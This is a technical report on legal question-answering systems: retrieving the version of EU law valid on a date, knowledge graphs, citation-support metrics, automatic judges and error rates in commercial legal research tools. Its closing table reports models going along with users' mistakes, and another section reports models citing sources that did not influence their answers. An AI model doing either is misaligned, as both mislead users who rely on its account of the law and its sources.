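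The system's own copy of the act can also be out of date. DATUREX's *Art. 113 AI Act*, a page from a German data protection consultancy, reproduces the article with its CELEX number and Official Journal reference. DATUREX retrieved the text on 18 June 2026, five weeks before the EU published the amendment, and the page still had the old wording on 13 August. The page displays the retrieval date, which would alert a careful reader that the text may be outdated.

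Finally, an answer can be right while its link opens an outdated version of the law. If the assistant gives the new date, 2 December 2027, but cites the AI Act by the ELI ending in `oj`, the link opens the July 2024 text. The reader finds the old dates there and may conclude that the assistant made up the new one.

The usual citation checks would not catch the wrong answer. Article 113 exists, the link opens an authentic text, the quotation matches, and the original article entails that the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 August 2026. Comparing the quotation with the current text might not help. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, which shows that the amendment kept the sentence "It shall apply from 2 August 2026" and changed the exceptions below it.

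### What the date on a consolidated text means

Amending acts usually state only the new wording. Regulation 2026/1744 replaces point (c) of Article 113 without repeating the old text, so a reader needs the original act as well to work out what the article now requires. EUR-Lex combines the acts in consolidated texts, which have no legal force. EUR-Lex's *Consolidation* explains that this distinguishes them from a codification, which the EU adopts as a new act to replace the old ones.

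According to EUR-Lex, tags in each consolidated text show which act each part comes from. A system can use these tags to cite the acts that make the wording legally binding, for example "Article 113 of Regulation 2024/1689, as amended by Article 1(40) of Regulation 2026/1744".

EUR-Lex's *Consolidation methodology* sets out how to choose the start date of each consolidated version. It is normally the date the amendment starts to apply, or the date of entry into force if the amending act gives no date of application. This is why the consolidated patients' rights directive is dated 12 January 2025, although the regulation that deleted its Article 15 dates from 2021.

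The rule has exceptions that can mislead a program:

- A corrigendum has no date of its own, so the corrected text gets the publication date of the original act. This probably explains why EUR-Lex has a number for a consolidated AI Act dated 12 July 2024, before the Act was even in force. Such a version may contain corrections that nobody could have read in July 2024.
- A directive may tell member states to apply new measures by a deadline "at the latest". The start date is then the date of entry into force, so the consolidated text can show new wording while national law lawfully follows the old one.

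EUR-Lex does not consolidate some short-lived acts on agricultural markets, and acts that have never been amended or corrected have no consolidated version. A system that downloaded only the consolidated texts would miss these acts, so it also needs the originals.

### Choosing the version before the search

Point-in-time retrieval makes the date part of the search. The system stores each version of a provision with a start date and an end date. The end date is the day the next version starts or the day a repeal takes effect, and the current version has none. A version *v* is valid on a date *d* if

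start(*v*) ≤ *d* < end(*v*).

The system then answers a question in three steps:

1. It determines the date that the question concerns. "Do the rules apply to us?" concerns today. In *AF*, the Romanian reimbursement case, the patient had surgery in 2018, so a question about his claim concerns the wording of 2018. If the date is unclear and would change the answer, the system asks.
2. It selects the version of each provision that was valid on that date and sets aside the others.
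3. It searches the selected versions by similarity and keywords, as usual.

Filtering by date should happen before the search, because filtering afterwards can discard every result. Suppose an act has had twelve versions and the system searches all of them for the ten closest chunks. All ten could be older copies of the same article, and a later filter would remove them all. Storing dates for each provision, and not only for the whole act, also saves space, because an article that has never been amended needs only one entry.

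The first step is the least reliable because a language model usually has to infer the date from the question. A company that asks about software "from 2025" may mean the date of sale, the date of a complaint or just the product's name.

For the AI Act, the question-answering system needs a fourth step, which is to look up in Article 113 when a provision applies and check whether a transitional rule such as Article 111(2) changes the result. The Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 contains Articles 8 to 15, the requirements for high-risk systems, because they have been part of the Act since 2024. A search for the text valid on 5 December 2026 will return them, but no high-risk system has to meet them before December 2027.

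### Similarity search and legal validity

In the June 2026 survey *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim argues that no improvement in similarity search can solve this problem, because the legal events that determine whether a norm is in force are not part of its wording. A norm is in force on a given date only if a recognised legal event, such as an act's entry into force, has given it effect by then and no later event has ended or changed it. The text of July 2024, for example, contains no sign that the EU amended it in July 2026. On this argument, a system that compares only the wording of a question with the wording of a passage cannot tell valid law from superseded law.

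In the AI Act, for example, the date for Annex I systems changed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, a difference of one digit. Sentences stating the old and new dates would have almost the same vectors, and nothing in a question about medical devices would favour the newer sentence.

The whole architecture is not necessarily unsuitable, because a developer can add start and end dates to each chunk, filter by them, and keep the ordinary search. This is a small version of what de Martim asks for, which is that systems determine validity from explicit records instead of relying on the model's guess. The table shows how much of the problem this filter solves.

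| Case | With a simple date filter | What else the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new wording of Article 113 | Solved | Nothing |
| Articles 8 to 15, in force but not yet applicable | Returns them as valid | A date of application for each provision |
| Software on the market before December 2027 | Gives a date that may not matter | The transitional rule and the product's history |
| A 2018 operation and the 2025 judgment in *AF* | Drops the judgment, if the filter covers all documents | Separate treatment of judgments |
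| Recitals that describe the law before an amendment | Returns them as current | Labels that separate recitals from rules |

The last case can occur in the amending regulation itself. In recital 1, the European Parliament and Council describe the law they were about to change and state that all the AI Act's rules would apply by 2 August 2027. The recital closely matches a question about when the AI Act applies fully, and it comes from the newest regulation on the subject, which is in force. A date filter would therefore accept it, and a rule that prefers the most recent document would rank it first.

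The judgment in *AF* is a good reason not to apply the filter too widely. Someone with a similar claim from 2018 needs the old wording of the legislation but the newest case law.

De Martim also points to changes that no filter can record in advance. A new act may contradict an older one without mentioning it, and lawyers may disagree about whether the new act repealed the older rule. De Martim recommends flagging such cases for a person to interpret.

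Simple date filters solve the most obvious problem but leave several others. A public assistant could next add a date of application to each provision, which would take little work because ELI metadata already has separate fields for entry into force and application.

### Temporal knowledge graphs

Some of the harder cases require a record of how provisions, versions and acts relate to each other. A knowledge graph stores things as nodes and the relations between them as links. A temporal knowledge graph also stores when each relation held. In such a graph, point (c) of Article 113 would be one node with two versions, the second replacing the first on 27 July 2026. The amendment would be another node, linked to the version it ended and the version it created.

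De Martim (2025), in *Deterministic Legal Agents*, first published in October 2025, specifies how a language model should query a graph of this kind. One option is to let the model write its own database queries. But the model may forget the condition on the date, and the database will then return a well-formed result with outdated law in it. De Martim's design gives the model a fixed set of operations instead. For the company's question, the process could go like this:

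1. The model turns the question into a plan: find the provision on when the high-risk rules apply, as of 5 December 2026.
2. A discovery operation, which may use similarity search, returns a ranked list of candidates with their identifiers, and the model chooses Article 113.
3. Fixed operations fetch the version valid on that date, the lines above point (c), and the act that introduced the wording.
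4. The model writes the answer, and the system keeps a log of every step.

The operations in step 3 always return the same result for the same identifier, date and graph. De Martim calls this principle "Probability Isolation", because it confines the model's unpredictability to interpreting the question, finding a starting point and writing the answer. A reader could use the log to see which version the system chose and which act produced that version.

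The design does not guarantee a correct answer. If the model picks the wrong date in step 1, the graph will return the wrong version. If an editor enters an amendment late, answers will miss it until then. The model can also misstate the provision when it writes the final text. De Martim presents the design as a specification and reports no test of how many errors it would prevent compared with a date filter.

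A graph is probably worth the work of building and maintaining it for every act it covers if a parliament or legal publisher has to reconstruct the law on any date and show who changed it. An assistant that mostly answers questions about current rules can start with dated provisions and add links between acts when questions require them.

### Testing a system on a change in the law

Ordinary test questions may hide a model's reliance on outdated law, because the expected answers also become outdated, as in EUDial. In Harvard's experiment with French law, one model relied on an expired rule, but the questions did not target amendments.

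An amendment with known dates allows a more precise test. The developer asks the same question for dates before and after the change and records the correct answer for each.

| Question | Date | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| From when do the high-risk rules cover recruitment software? | 1 June 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| The same | 25 July 2026 | 2 August 2026, since the amendment was not yet in force |
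| The same | 5 December 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Does the ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images apply? | 1 October 2026 | No, from 2 December 2026 |
| The same | 5 December 2026 | Yes |
| From when have the rules for general-purpose AI models applied? | 5 December 2026 | 2 August 2025, as before the amendment |

The question for 25 July tests whether the system can tell publication from entry into force. The last question is a control, which a system would fail if it had only learned to give a later date than expected.

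To find the cause of an error, the developer can run the questions under different conditions. Answers given without any documents show what the model learned in training. Putting only the valid version in the prompt tests whether the model follows the text when it conflicts with that training. Supplying both versions with their dates tests whether it selects the valid one. If the model passes all of these tests and the complete system still fails, the fault is probably in the retrieval or the collection. The developer should score the citation separately from the answer, because the link can lead to the old text even when the date is right.

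### Keeping the collection current

Some systems re-index their collection on a fixed schedule. For the AI Act, a monthly schedule could have been too slow. The EU published the amendment on a Friday and it entered into force the following Monday. A daily check for changes is safer, and several signals are available:

- A program can query Cellar every day for new acts that amend one in the collection.
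- On the page of an amended act, EUR-Lex displays the notice "This act has been changed" with a link to the consolidated version.
- Registered EUR-Lex users can turn a saved search into an RSS feed that updates whenever there is a new result, according to Middle Temple Library's *Quick Guide to EUR-Lex*. This suits a small team without programmers.

The last trigger for updating a stored answer is the date on which a provision begins to apply. The new ban on certain AI systems began to apply on 2 December 2026, but its wording had been in the Official Journal since July. A stored answer from November saying that the ban "will apply" became outdated that day, with no new document to trigger an update. The system therefore needs a list of future dates of application, taken from the acts.

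When an amendment arrives, the system should keep the old version with an end date and add the new one. It should delete any stored answers that cite the changed provision and rerun the dated test questions. Proposals and political agreements can stay in the collection, but the system should label them as such and keep them out of answers about current law.

Explanatory sources need their own review dates. A sensible rule is to review each text after a fixed period, such as six months, or on the next legal date it mentions, whichever comes first. An amendment to any act it cites should trigger an immediate review. AskEP's posts often name an act but no article, so after an amendment an editor would have to check many posts that turn out to be unaffected.

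A post that fails the review should be removed from the search index but kept in an archive, with a note of when and why it was withdrawn and a link to its replacement. Someone may later need to know why the assistant gave a certain answer in 2025.

The European Parliament's research service updates its AI Act briefing in place. *AI Act* (2025) still has the same document number as the 2025 version, but since the update of 21 October 2026 it has given 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. As of May 2026, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gave 2 August 2027 for the full roll-out, and the Commission now gives 2 August 2028. Updating in place means readers don't have to choose between an old page and a new one, but nobody can verify an older answer unless the system kept a dated copy.

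A recently updated page can also be wrong. The research service's revised page has the correct dates for the high-risk rules, but it gives 29 May 2026 as the date Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment. The Official Journal gives 16 June for Parliament's position and 29 June for the Council's decision. For legal dates, a system should use the Official Journal even when a newer official page is available.

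## Measuring whether the sources support the answer

Measuring how often an assistant's citations fail requires a rule for deciding when a source supports a statement. Most current scores derive from two papers, one that defined a test for human annotators and one that automated it. Both papers deal with general questions, so a legal assistant can score well on their measures while citing law that has changed.

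### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test for human judges. A statement *s* is attributable to identified sources (AIS) if an ordinary reader would accept "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the passage the system supplies with the statement. A reader would accept "According to Article 7(4) of the patients' rights directive, your country must pay up to what the treatment would have cost at home", but not "According to Article 7(4), you will get back everything you paid".

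Annotators first decide whether they can understand the statement, and then whether the passage supports it. Many sentences depend on the ones before them. To check "It covers private clinics too", for example, annotators work out that "it" refers to the pay-first route, then test the sentence with "it" replaced by "the pay-first route".

The definition also includes a time, which only settles what the statement means, for example which year "last year" refers to. It doesn't check that the source is current, so "According to *P*, *s*" can still be true if *P* is a repealed provision. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source and the truth of the statement to other tests.

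Even this narrow test sometimes requires background knowledge. In one of their examples, the passage gives the running times of three films and the statement gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy and add the numbers. Similarly, Article 8(2) of the Directive supports a statement about hip replacements only for a reader who knows that the operation usually involves a night in hospital. Annotators can reasonably disagree about how much of this knowledge to assume.

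### Citation recall and precision

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turned the test into two scores that a program can calculate. Their benchmark, ALCE, splits an answer into *n* statements, normally one per sentence. Let *C*ᵢ be the passages that statement *s*ᵢ cites, and let φ(*p*, *s*) be 1 if passage *p* entails statement *s* and 0 if it does not.

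Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations support. Each statement gets a score *r*ᵢ, which is 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) = 1, with all its cited passages joined together. Otherwise *r*ᵢ is 0. Then

recall = (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to supporting their statement. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support it without *c*:

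φ(*c*, *s*ᵢ) = 0 and φ(*C*ᵢ without *c*, *s*ᵢ) = 1.

A citation counts if its statement has *r*ᵢ = 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Then

precision = citations that count / all citations.

The rule counts provisions that support a statement only in combination. For example, a sentence might give both the cap on reimbursement and the possible need for authorisation, citing Articles 7(4) and 8(2). Neither article supports the whole sentence, but removing either would leave half of it unsupported, so both count. However, ALCE treats a citation as irrelevant if it supports only part of a statement and the other citations already support all of it, though a reader might find that citation useful.

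To calculate φ, Gao and colleagues used an entailment model, a language model trained to decide whether one text entails another. It takes the passage and the statement as input and outputs 1 if the passage entails the statement and 0 if it doesn't. Its output matched human annotators' judgments for 85% of statements on recall and 78% of citations on precision.

Evaluators still use the two scores, but they now often use a general language model as the judge instead of an entailment model. The judge is given the statement, the passage and grading instructions, and it can assign more than two grades. At TREC 2024, an evaluation campaign for search systems, GPT-4o graded support as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0), as Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) describe in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*.

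A judge can also look beyond the cited passage. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives it the question, the whole answer and the passages that the system retrieved but did not cite. In one of the paper's examples, an explanation of inertia cites a science-fiction script, which supports the sentence, but a physics book would be a better source. The judge can also use the wider context to identify sentences that need no citation, such as those that repeat the question or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences. In a sample of 1,200 answers to general questions, annotators traced 13% of statements to something other than the retrieved passages. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of individual statements, compared with 0.41 for entailment-based recall (1 would be a perfect correlation).

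### Four statements and five citations

Suppose that an assistant gives the woman who needs a hip replacement the following answer. The decree is an invented national rule.

| Statement | Citations | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Your country must in principle reimburse treatment abroad that it would cover at home. | [1] Article 7(1) of the Directive | Yes |
| 2. It must pay up to the home rate, but no more than the actual cost. | [2] Article 7(4) of the Directive, [3] Article 19 of Regulation 883/2004 | Yes, by [2] alone |
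| 3. You need authorisation only for a hospital stay of three nights or more. | [4] Article 2 of the national decree | Yes |
| 4. The national contact point will apply for authorisation for you. | [5] Article 6 of the Directive | No |

Three of the four statements are supported, so recall is 3/4. Three of the five citations count, [1], [2] and [4], so precision is 3/5. Citation [3] is irrelevant because Article 19 doesn't contain the cap and [2] is sufficient without it. Citation [5] doesn't count because Article 6 requires countries to designate a contact point but doesn't require them to have it apply on patients' behalf.

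Suppose that the government has since lowered the threshold in the decree from three nights to one, and that [4] points to the old version. The old text still entails statement 3, so recall remains 3/4 and precision 3/5. But only two of the four statements are supported by law in force. If the woman expects to stay two nights, she might travel without authorisation and lose her reimbursement.

### What a legal test has to add

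A rater needs the same dates and version records as point-in-time retrieval to notice that an answer relies on an old decree. Even with these, dates alone may not settle which version applies, because newer rules sometimes apply to earlier events, for example when they protect people's rights better. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) treats choosing the version as a legal task in itself.

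Programs can do part of this checking by testing whether a cited source is out of date. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark for Thai law, takes every section that a correct answer cites and compares the version in force on the date of the original decision with the version in force on 1 September 2026. A program then labels the section as unchanged, amended or repealed. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a simpler list of which document replaced which and when. It counts a source as out of date if another document replaced it on or before the date in question.

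The version of a provision that an answer applies also needs its own score. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a judge decides separately whether the conclusion is correct, whether the answer identifies the right provisions and whether it applies the right versions of them.

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores each citation in Chinese legal research reports for existence, fidelity (whether the report describes the source accurately) and applicability (whether the source supports the claim). It multiplies the three scores for each citation and averages the results over all citations. A citation to an expired law gets half credit for existence.

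On this scale, the invented answer would score (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0)/5 = 0.5 if the judge found [3] and [5] irrelevant. With the current decree it would score 0.6, so citing the outdated one lowers the score by only 0.1, a small penalty for such a serious error. The same rule would also penalise an answer about a 2018 operation for correctly citing a provision that has since expired. A legal test should therefore check whether the cited version was in force on the date the question concerns.

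Entailment tests also don't check whether a source is binding. A statement copied from an AskEP post would pass the "according to" test with a link to the post, even though the post isn't binding. For EU texts, a program can often check whether a source is binding from its CELEX number, without an evaluator. This is harder for case law. Verma's test of American citations scores support as yes or no and doesn't check whether a precedent binds the court or whether a later decision has overruled it.

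Missing exceptions require a different kind of test, because recall and precision are calculated only from the sentences in the answer. If the assistant deleted statements 3 and 4, recall would rise from 3/4 to a perfect 2/2, but the woman would get an answer that doesn't mention authorisation. Li and colleagues give half credit when a report omits a key condition of the source it cites, but this may not catch the omission of an exception in a different article. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), one lawyer's review procedure also includes opening each citation and checking how separate provisions and definitions affect each other.

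The test for exceptions therefore has to start from the law. An expert lists the points a correct answer must contain, and a rater checks whether the answer contains them. For the hip replacement, the list would include the possible need for authorisation under Article 8(2). ALCE has a similar measure called claim recall. A language model breaks a reference answer into three short claims, and the entailment model checks how many of them the new answer entails. For legal questions, someone has to check that these claims include the exceptions.

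### Comparing citations with known articles

A provision can support a sentence in an answer without governing the case. For example, Article 19 of the Regulation can support a sentence in an answer about planned surgery, even though it does not govern planned surgery. An evaluator can detect this by recording in advance which articles answer each question.

Redelaar, van Drie and colleagues (2024), in *Attributed Question Answering for Preconditions in the Dutch Law*, did this for 102 questions, such as when a court can end a parent's custody. They built the dataset in four steps:

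1. They sampled 25 Dutch laws at random, after excluding technical and administrative ones.
2. They looked for phrases such as "only if" and "on condition that", which introduce legal conditions.
3. They wrote 110 questions about these conditions, with answers that stay close to the law's wording and refer to the articles.
4. A legal expert checked the questions and answers. They corrected some and dropped those that were too vague or too complex to verify, which left 102.

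Their evaluation method extends ALCE. They kept its three dimensions (fluency, correctness and citation quality) but replaced the entailment test for citations with a comparison against the known articles. If *K* is the set of known articles and *B* the set that the system cites, then

recall = |*K* ∩ *B*| / |*K*| and precision = |*K* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|.

These scores have the same names as ALCE's, but they measure whether the system found the expected law. A third score, the hit rate, is the share of questions for which the system cites at least one correct article.

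The systems searched 22,462 articles and passed three chunks to the language model.

| Language model | Recall | Precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dutch version | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| GEITje 7B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The paper's text credits GPT-3.5 Turbo with the best precision, which contradicts these figures.

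GPT-4o usually cited a correct article when the search supplied one. The three chunks included a correct article for 84% of the questions with one embedding model and 87% with the other, and GPT-4o cited one for 83%. Better retrieval would therefore have improved its hit rate more than a better language model would. The weaker models often received the right article but did not cite it.

Scoring answers against known articles takes little work and is repeatable, since no evaluator has to interpret the law each time. But this method penalises a system that cites a different, equally valid provision. It also doesn't show whether any particular sentence is supported, because the systems in this test listed their sources at the end of the answer. The questions are probably easier to match to the right articles than a citizen's would be, since Redelaar and colleagues derived them from the text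 of the law.

### Why similar wording is not support

ROUGE-L is a common score for comparing a generated text with a reference. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the generated text. ROUGE-L combines the two.

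Take as the reference "The country may require prior authorisation for overnight hospital care", which has ten words. An assistant writes "The country may not require prior authorisation for overnight hospital care". All ten words appear in order, so recall is 1, precision is 10/11 and the combined score is

2 · 1 · (10/11) / (1 + 10/11) ≈ 0.95.

Another assistant writes, "You might have to ask your insurer first if you will spend a night on a ward". This sentence conveys the rule fairly well but shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0.

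Embedding similarity would recognise the paraphrase, but it is the same in both directions, while entailment often holds in only one. "Countries may require authorisation for overnight care and for costly equipment" entails "Countries may require authorisation for overnight care", but not the reverse. A single similarity score cannot distinguish a citation that supports the whole statement from one that supports half of it. The overlap scores for LexGuide, the dialogue system built on AskEP's links, have the same limitation.

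In the Dutch results, the model whose answers scored closer to the reference answers cited correct articles less often. GEITje scored higher than the Dutch version of Llama on ROUGE-L (0.38 against 0.34), and a language model rated GEITje's answers as more consistent with the reference answers (0.82 against 0.63). But GEITje cited a correct article for only 23% of the questions, compared with 37% for Llama.

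Gao and colleagues found a similar problem with ROUGE-L on general questions. Returning the first passage from the search scored 19.1 out of 100, almost as high as the 20.6 for ChatGPT's answers. On claim recall, the copied passage scored 3.0 and ChatGPT's answers scored 12.0.

Entailment scores have the opposite weakness. On another set of questions, copying a passage and citing it as the source scored 99.4% on both citation recall and precision, because any text entails itself. In *LegalCiteTrust*, the legal product Farui had the highest score for citation trustworthiness among seven systems, at 0.91, but covered only 40% of what the reports should have discussed. Evaluations should therefore report citation scores alongside a measure of how completely the system answered the question.

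### Did the model use the source it cites?

A citation can support a statement without having influenced it, because the model may have answered from its training. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced it. The answer and citation are the same either way, so comparing them with the source cannot show whether the citation is faithful. If a system searches for citations after writing the answer, those citations cannot be faithful, even if they are correct.

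Their test of Command R+ looks for unfaithful citations in four steps, using questions that real users had asked and that Wikipedia answers:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. A program takes a short phrase that carries a citation, such as "Emperor Penguin", and appends it to a different document.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its prompt.
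4. The program checks whether the model now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The appended phrase is typically two to four tokens long and adds no facts, so a model that relies on evidence should ignore it.

| Document that received the phrase | Questions | Altered document cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Document the model considered relevant but had not cited | 702 | 57% |
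| Document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The abstract's figure of up to 57% of citations is probably too high an estimate of how often the model answers from memory, because the documents in the last two rows were already about the subject, and a model could read one properly and still mistake it for support. The random documents provide cleaner evidence. The model also repeated the original phrase in its new answer in only 63% to 70% of cases.

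Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. Their estimate of about one citation in seven is much closer to 12% than to 57%. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines how the model generates citations internally.

Wallat and colleagues also describe, but did not run, a test that would suit legislation better. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the source should change the answer or the evidence behind it. A developer could edit the test copy of Article 8(2) to say three nights in hospital instead of one. A model that still answers "one night" and cites the edited article is not relying on the text it was given.

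The woman in dispute with her insurer needs only a correct citation, because the insurer will read the provision, not examine how the model produced the answer. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model actually relied on the provision it cites, matters more to the developer, who needs to know whether updating the collection will change the answers.

### How far judges agree with lawyers

Any score from an automatic judge is only as good as the judge, so evaluators compare a sample of its verdicts with those of people. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because two raters who mark almost everything as correct will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

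κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The judge accepted 62.1% of the answers and the humans 72.0%, so chance agreement is 0.621 · 0.720 + 0.379 · 0.280 ≈ 0.553, which gives Cohen's κ ≈ 0.74. The judge's errors were mostly from being too strict. Of all the answers, 10.8% were rejected by the judge but accepted by the humans, and 0.9% were accepted by the judge but rejected by the humans. The raters were two of the paper's authors, not legal specialists, and they had official answers to compare with.

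Results from other studies vary widely.

| Study | What the judge assessed | Human raters | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *LegalCiteTrust* | Existence, fidelity and applicability of citations | One legal expert | 0.82 |
| *AppellateGen* (2026) | Predicted outcome of an appeal | Four legal experts | 0.45 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) | Groundedness of answers to students about policy | Human raters | 0.40 |
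| *GANDR* (2026) | Which of four verdicts on support applies | Two law-trained annotators | 0.28 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Correctness of the same answers | Human raters | 0.14 |

In the best result, the judge agreed with the expert who labelled *LegalCiteTrust* more closely (0.84) than a second expert did (0.73) on whether reports described legislation accurately. The first expert had also led the work on the grading rules, so this shows that a judge can apply one expert's rules consistently, but other lawyers might grade differently.

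Disagreement among the human annotators is a less likely explanation for the weak result in *GANDR*, where their agreement with each other was 0.85. The judge and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked sufficient support but chose different verdicts. The annotators confirmed only 15 of the judge's 35 verdicts that a claim had the wrong citation. The judge did much better at the simpler task of grading whether answers were correct, with a weighted kappa of 0.85. A developer could therefore trust this kind of judge to pick out doubtful claims, but should have a person work out what is wrong with them.

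In *Unjamming Deferrals*, correctness was the harder task for the judge, GPT-5.4, which gave an average score of 1.44 out of 2, compared with 1.24 from the human raters. A judge therefore still needs checking even when it is a recent model. Model quality still matters, though. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), strong models agreed well with Korean lawyers, while weaker open models agreed only to a limited extent.

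Lawyers also disagree, which limits how well any judge can do. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts who graded the same 50 exam answers had an average weighted kappa of only 0.49. On 34 to 37 of those answers, a judge that combined several models came closer to the average of two experts than the third expert did. Two licensed lawyers agreed more closely in *GreekBarBench* (2025), where they graded facts, cited articles and analysis separately. They reached 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.

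A judge that makes many mistakes on individual citations can still rank systems fairly well. At TREC 2024, GPT-4o gave the same grade as a human for only 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. But the ranking of participating systems based on GPT-4o's grades was similar to the one based on human grades, with a rank correlation above 0.79. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the humans. In the invented healthcare answer, a lenient half mark for statement 4 would raise recall from 0.75 to 0.875.

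When another person re-examined a sample of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human assessors at TREC, that person sided with GPT-4o more often. The assessors had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of the sentence it was grading, which is dangerous in law, where a sentence often ends with its exception.

Choosing answers by an automatic score also makes that score less reliable. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. On one dataset this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points, but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6. The same effect may occur in *LegalCiteTrust*, where a model revised its reports using the verification results and the same verification method then scored the revisions. The citation score rose from 0.74 to 0.81 when the model received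 only the results showing which citations did not exist, and to 0.89 when it received the results of all three tests. Part of the gain may reflect how the verification method scores citations rather than better citations.

Most of a good legal assistant's citations will be correct, which makes agreement harder to interpret. If a lawyer finds 5 errors in 100 citations and the judge flags 5 different ones, they agree on 90% of the citations, but the judge has missed every error and kappa is slightly below zero. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends Gwet's AC2, another agreement statistic, alongside other measures for such unbalanced data. Counts of missed errors and false alarms are easier to act on. To get enough errors to count, a developer can plant them, for example by swapping in a superseded version of a provision, replacing a provision with an explanatory post, or deleting an exception.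 The developer can then report how many of each kind the judge catches.

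## How often legal answers with sources are wrong

Published error rates for AI answers about law and official rules range from about 6% to 90%. Much of this variation comes from what each test counts as an error, so the same set of answers can have a low error rate by one definition and a high one by another. The best-known figures, 17% to 33%, are for research tools that American lawyers were paying for in 2024.

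### Three research tools in spring 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial RAG systems. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large databases of cases and legislation. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by in-house lawyers at Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's parent company. LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" at the time.

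They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of picking the ones the tools got wrong:

- 80 were general research questions, some of them from preparation material for the bar exam.
- 70 depended on the place or the date, for example because a court had overruled an earlier case.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
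- 22 contained a false premise that a good answer would correct.

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Citing a real case from the wrong jurisdiction, or one that a court had since overruled, also counted, even if the answer described the case correctly. Refusals and answers that gave no source for their key statements counted as incomplete, and the rest counted as accurate.

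| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others, and it changes the ranking. When Ask Practical Law AI gave a usable answer, it was wrong almost half the time. It looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column mainly because it so rarely gave a usable answer.

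Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement made a whole answer count as wrong. If each statement has a 3% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, an answer with five statements has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with ten statements has a 26% chance. The same system can therefore have a much higher error rate per answer than per statement.

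The grading was lenient toward incomplete answers, which counted as correct if what they said was correct. For example, an assistant might tell the woman who needs a hip replacement that she can pay first and claim the money back, citing Article 7(1) of the patients' rights directive but never mentioning authorisation. That answer would probably be graded as accurate.

The grades look fairly reliable. A fourth person, working only from the written instructions, re-graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them (κ = 0.77). But the questions were designed to be hard, and Magesh and colleagues do not present their rates as an estimate of how often lawyers get a wrong answer in daily use.

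The rates are also old. LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool before the paper was finished. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, which makes the figures look more recent than they are, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave them in the present tense. Later tests use other questions and other systems, so they can't show how far these three products have improved.

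### What went wrong in those answers

Magesh and colleagues could compare the answers with the documents each tool had retrieved, because the tools displayed them, and suggest what caused the hallucinations. The table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinated answers to which each cause contributed. An answer could have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
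| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

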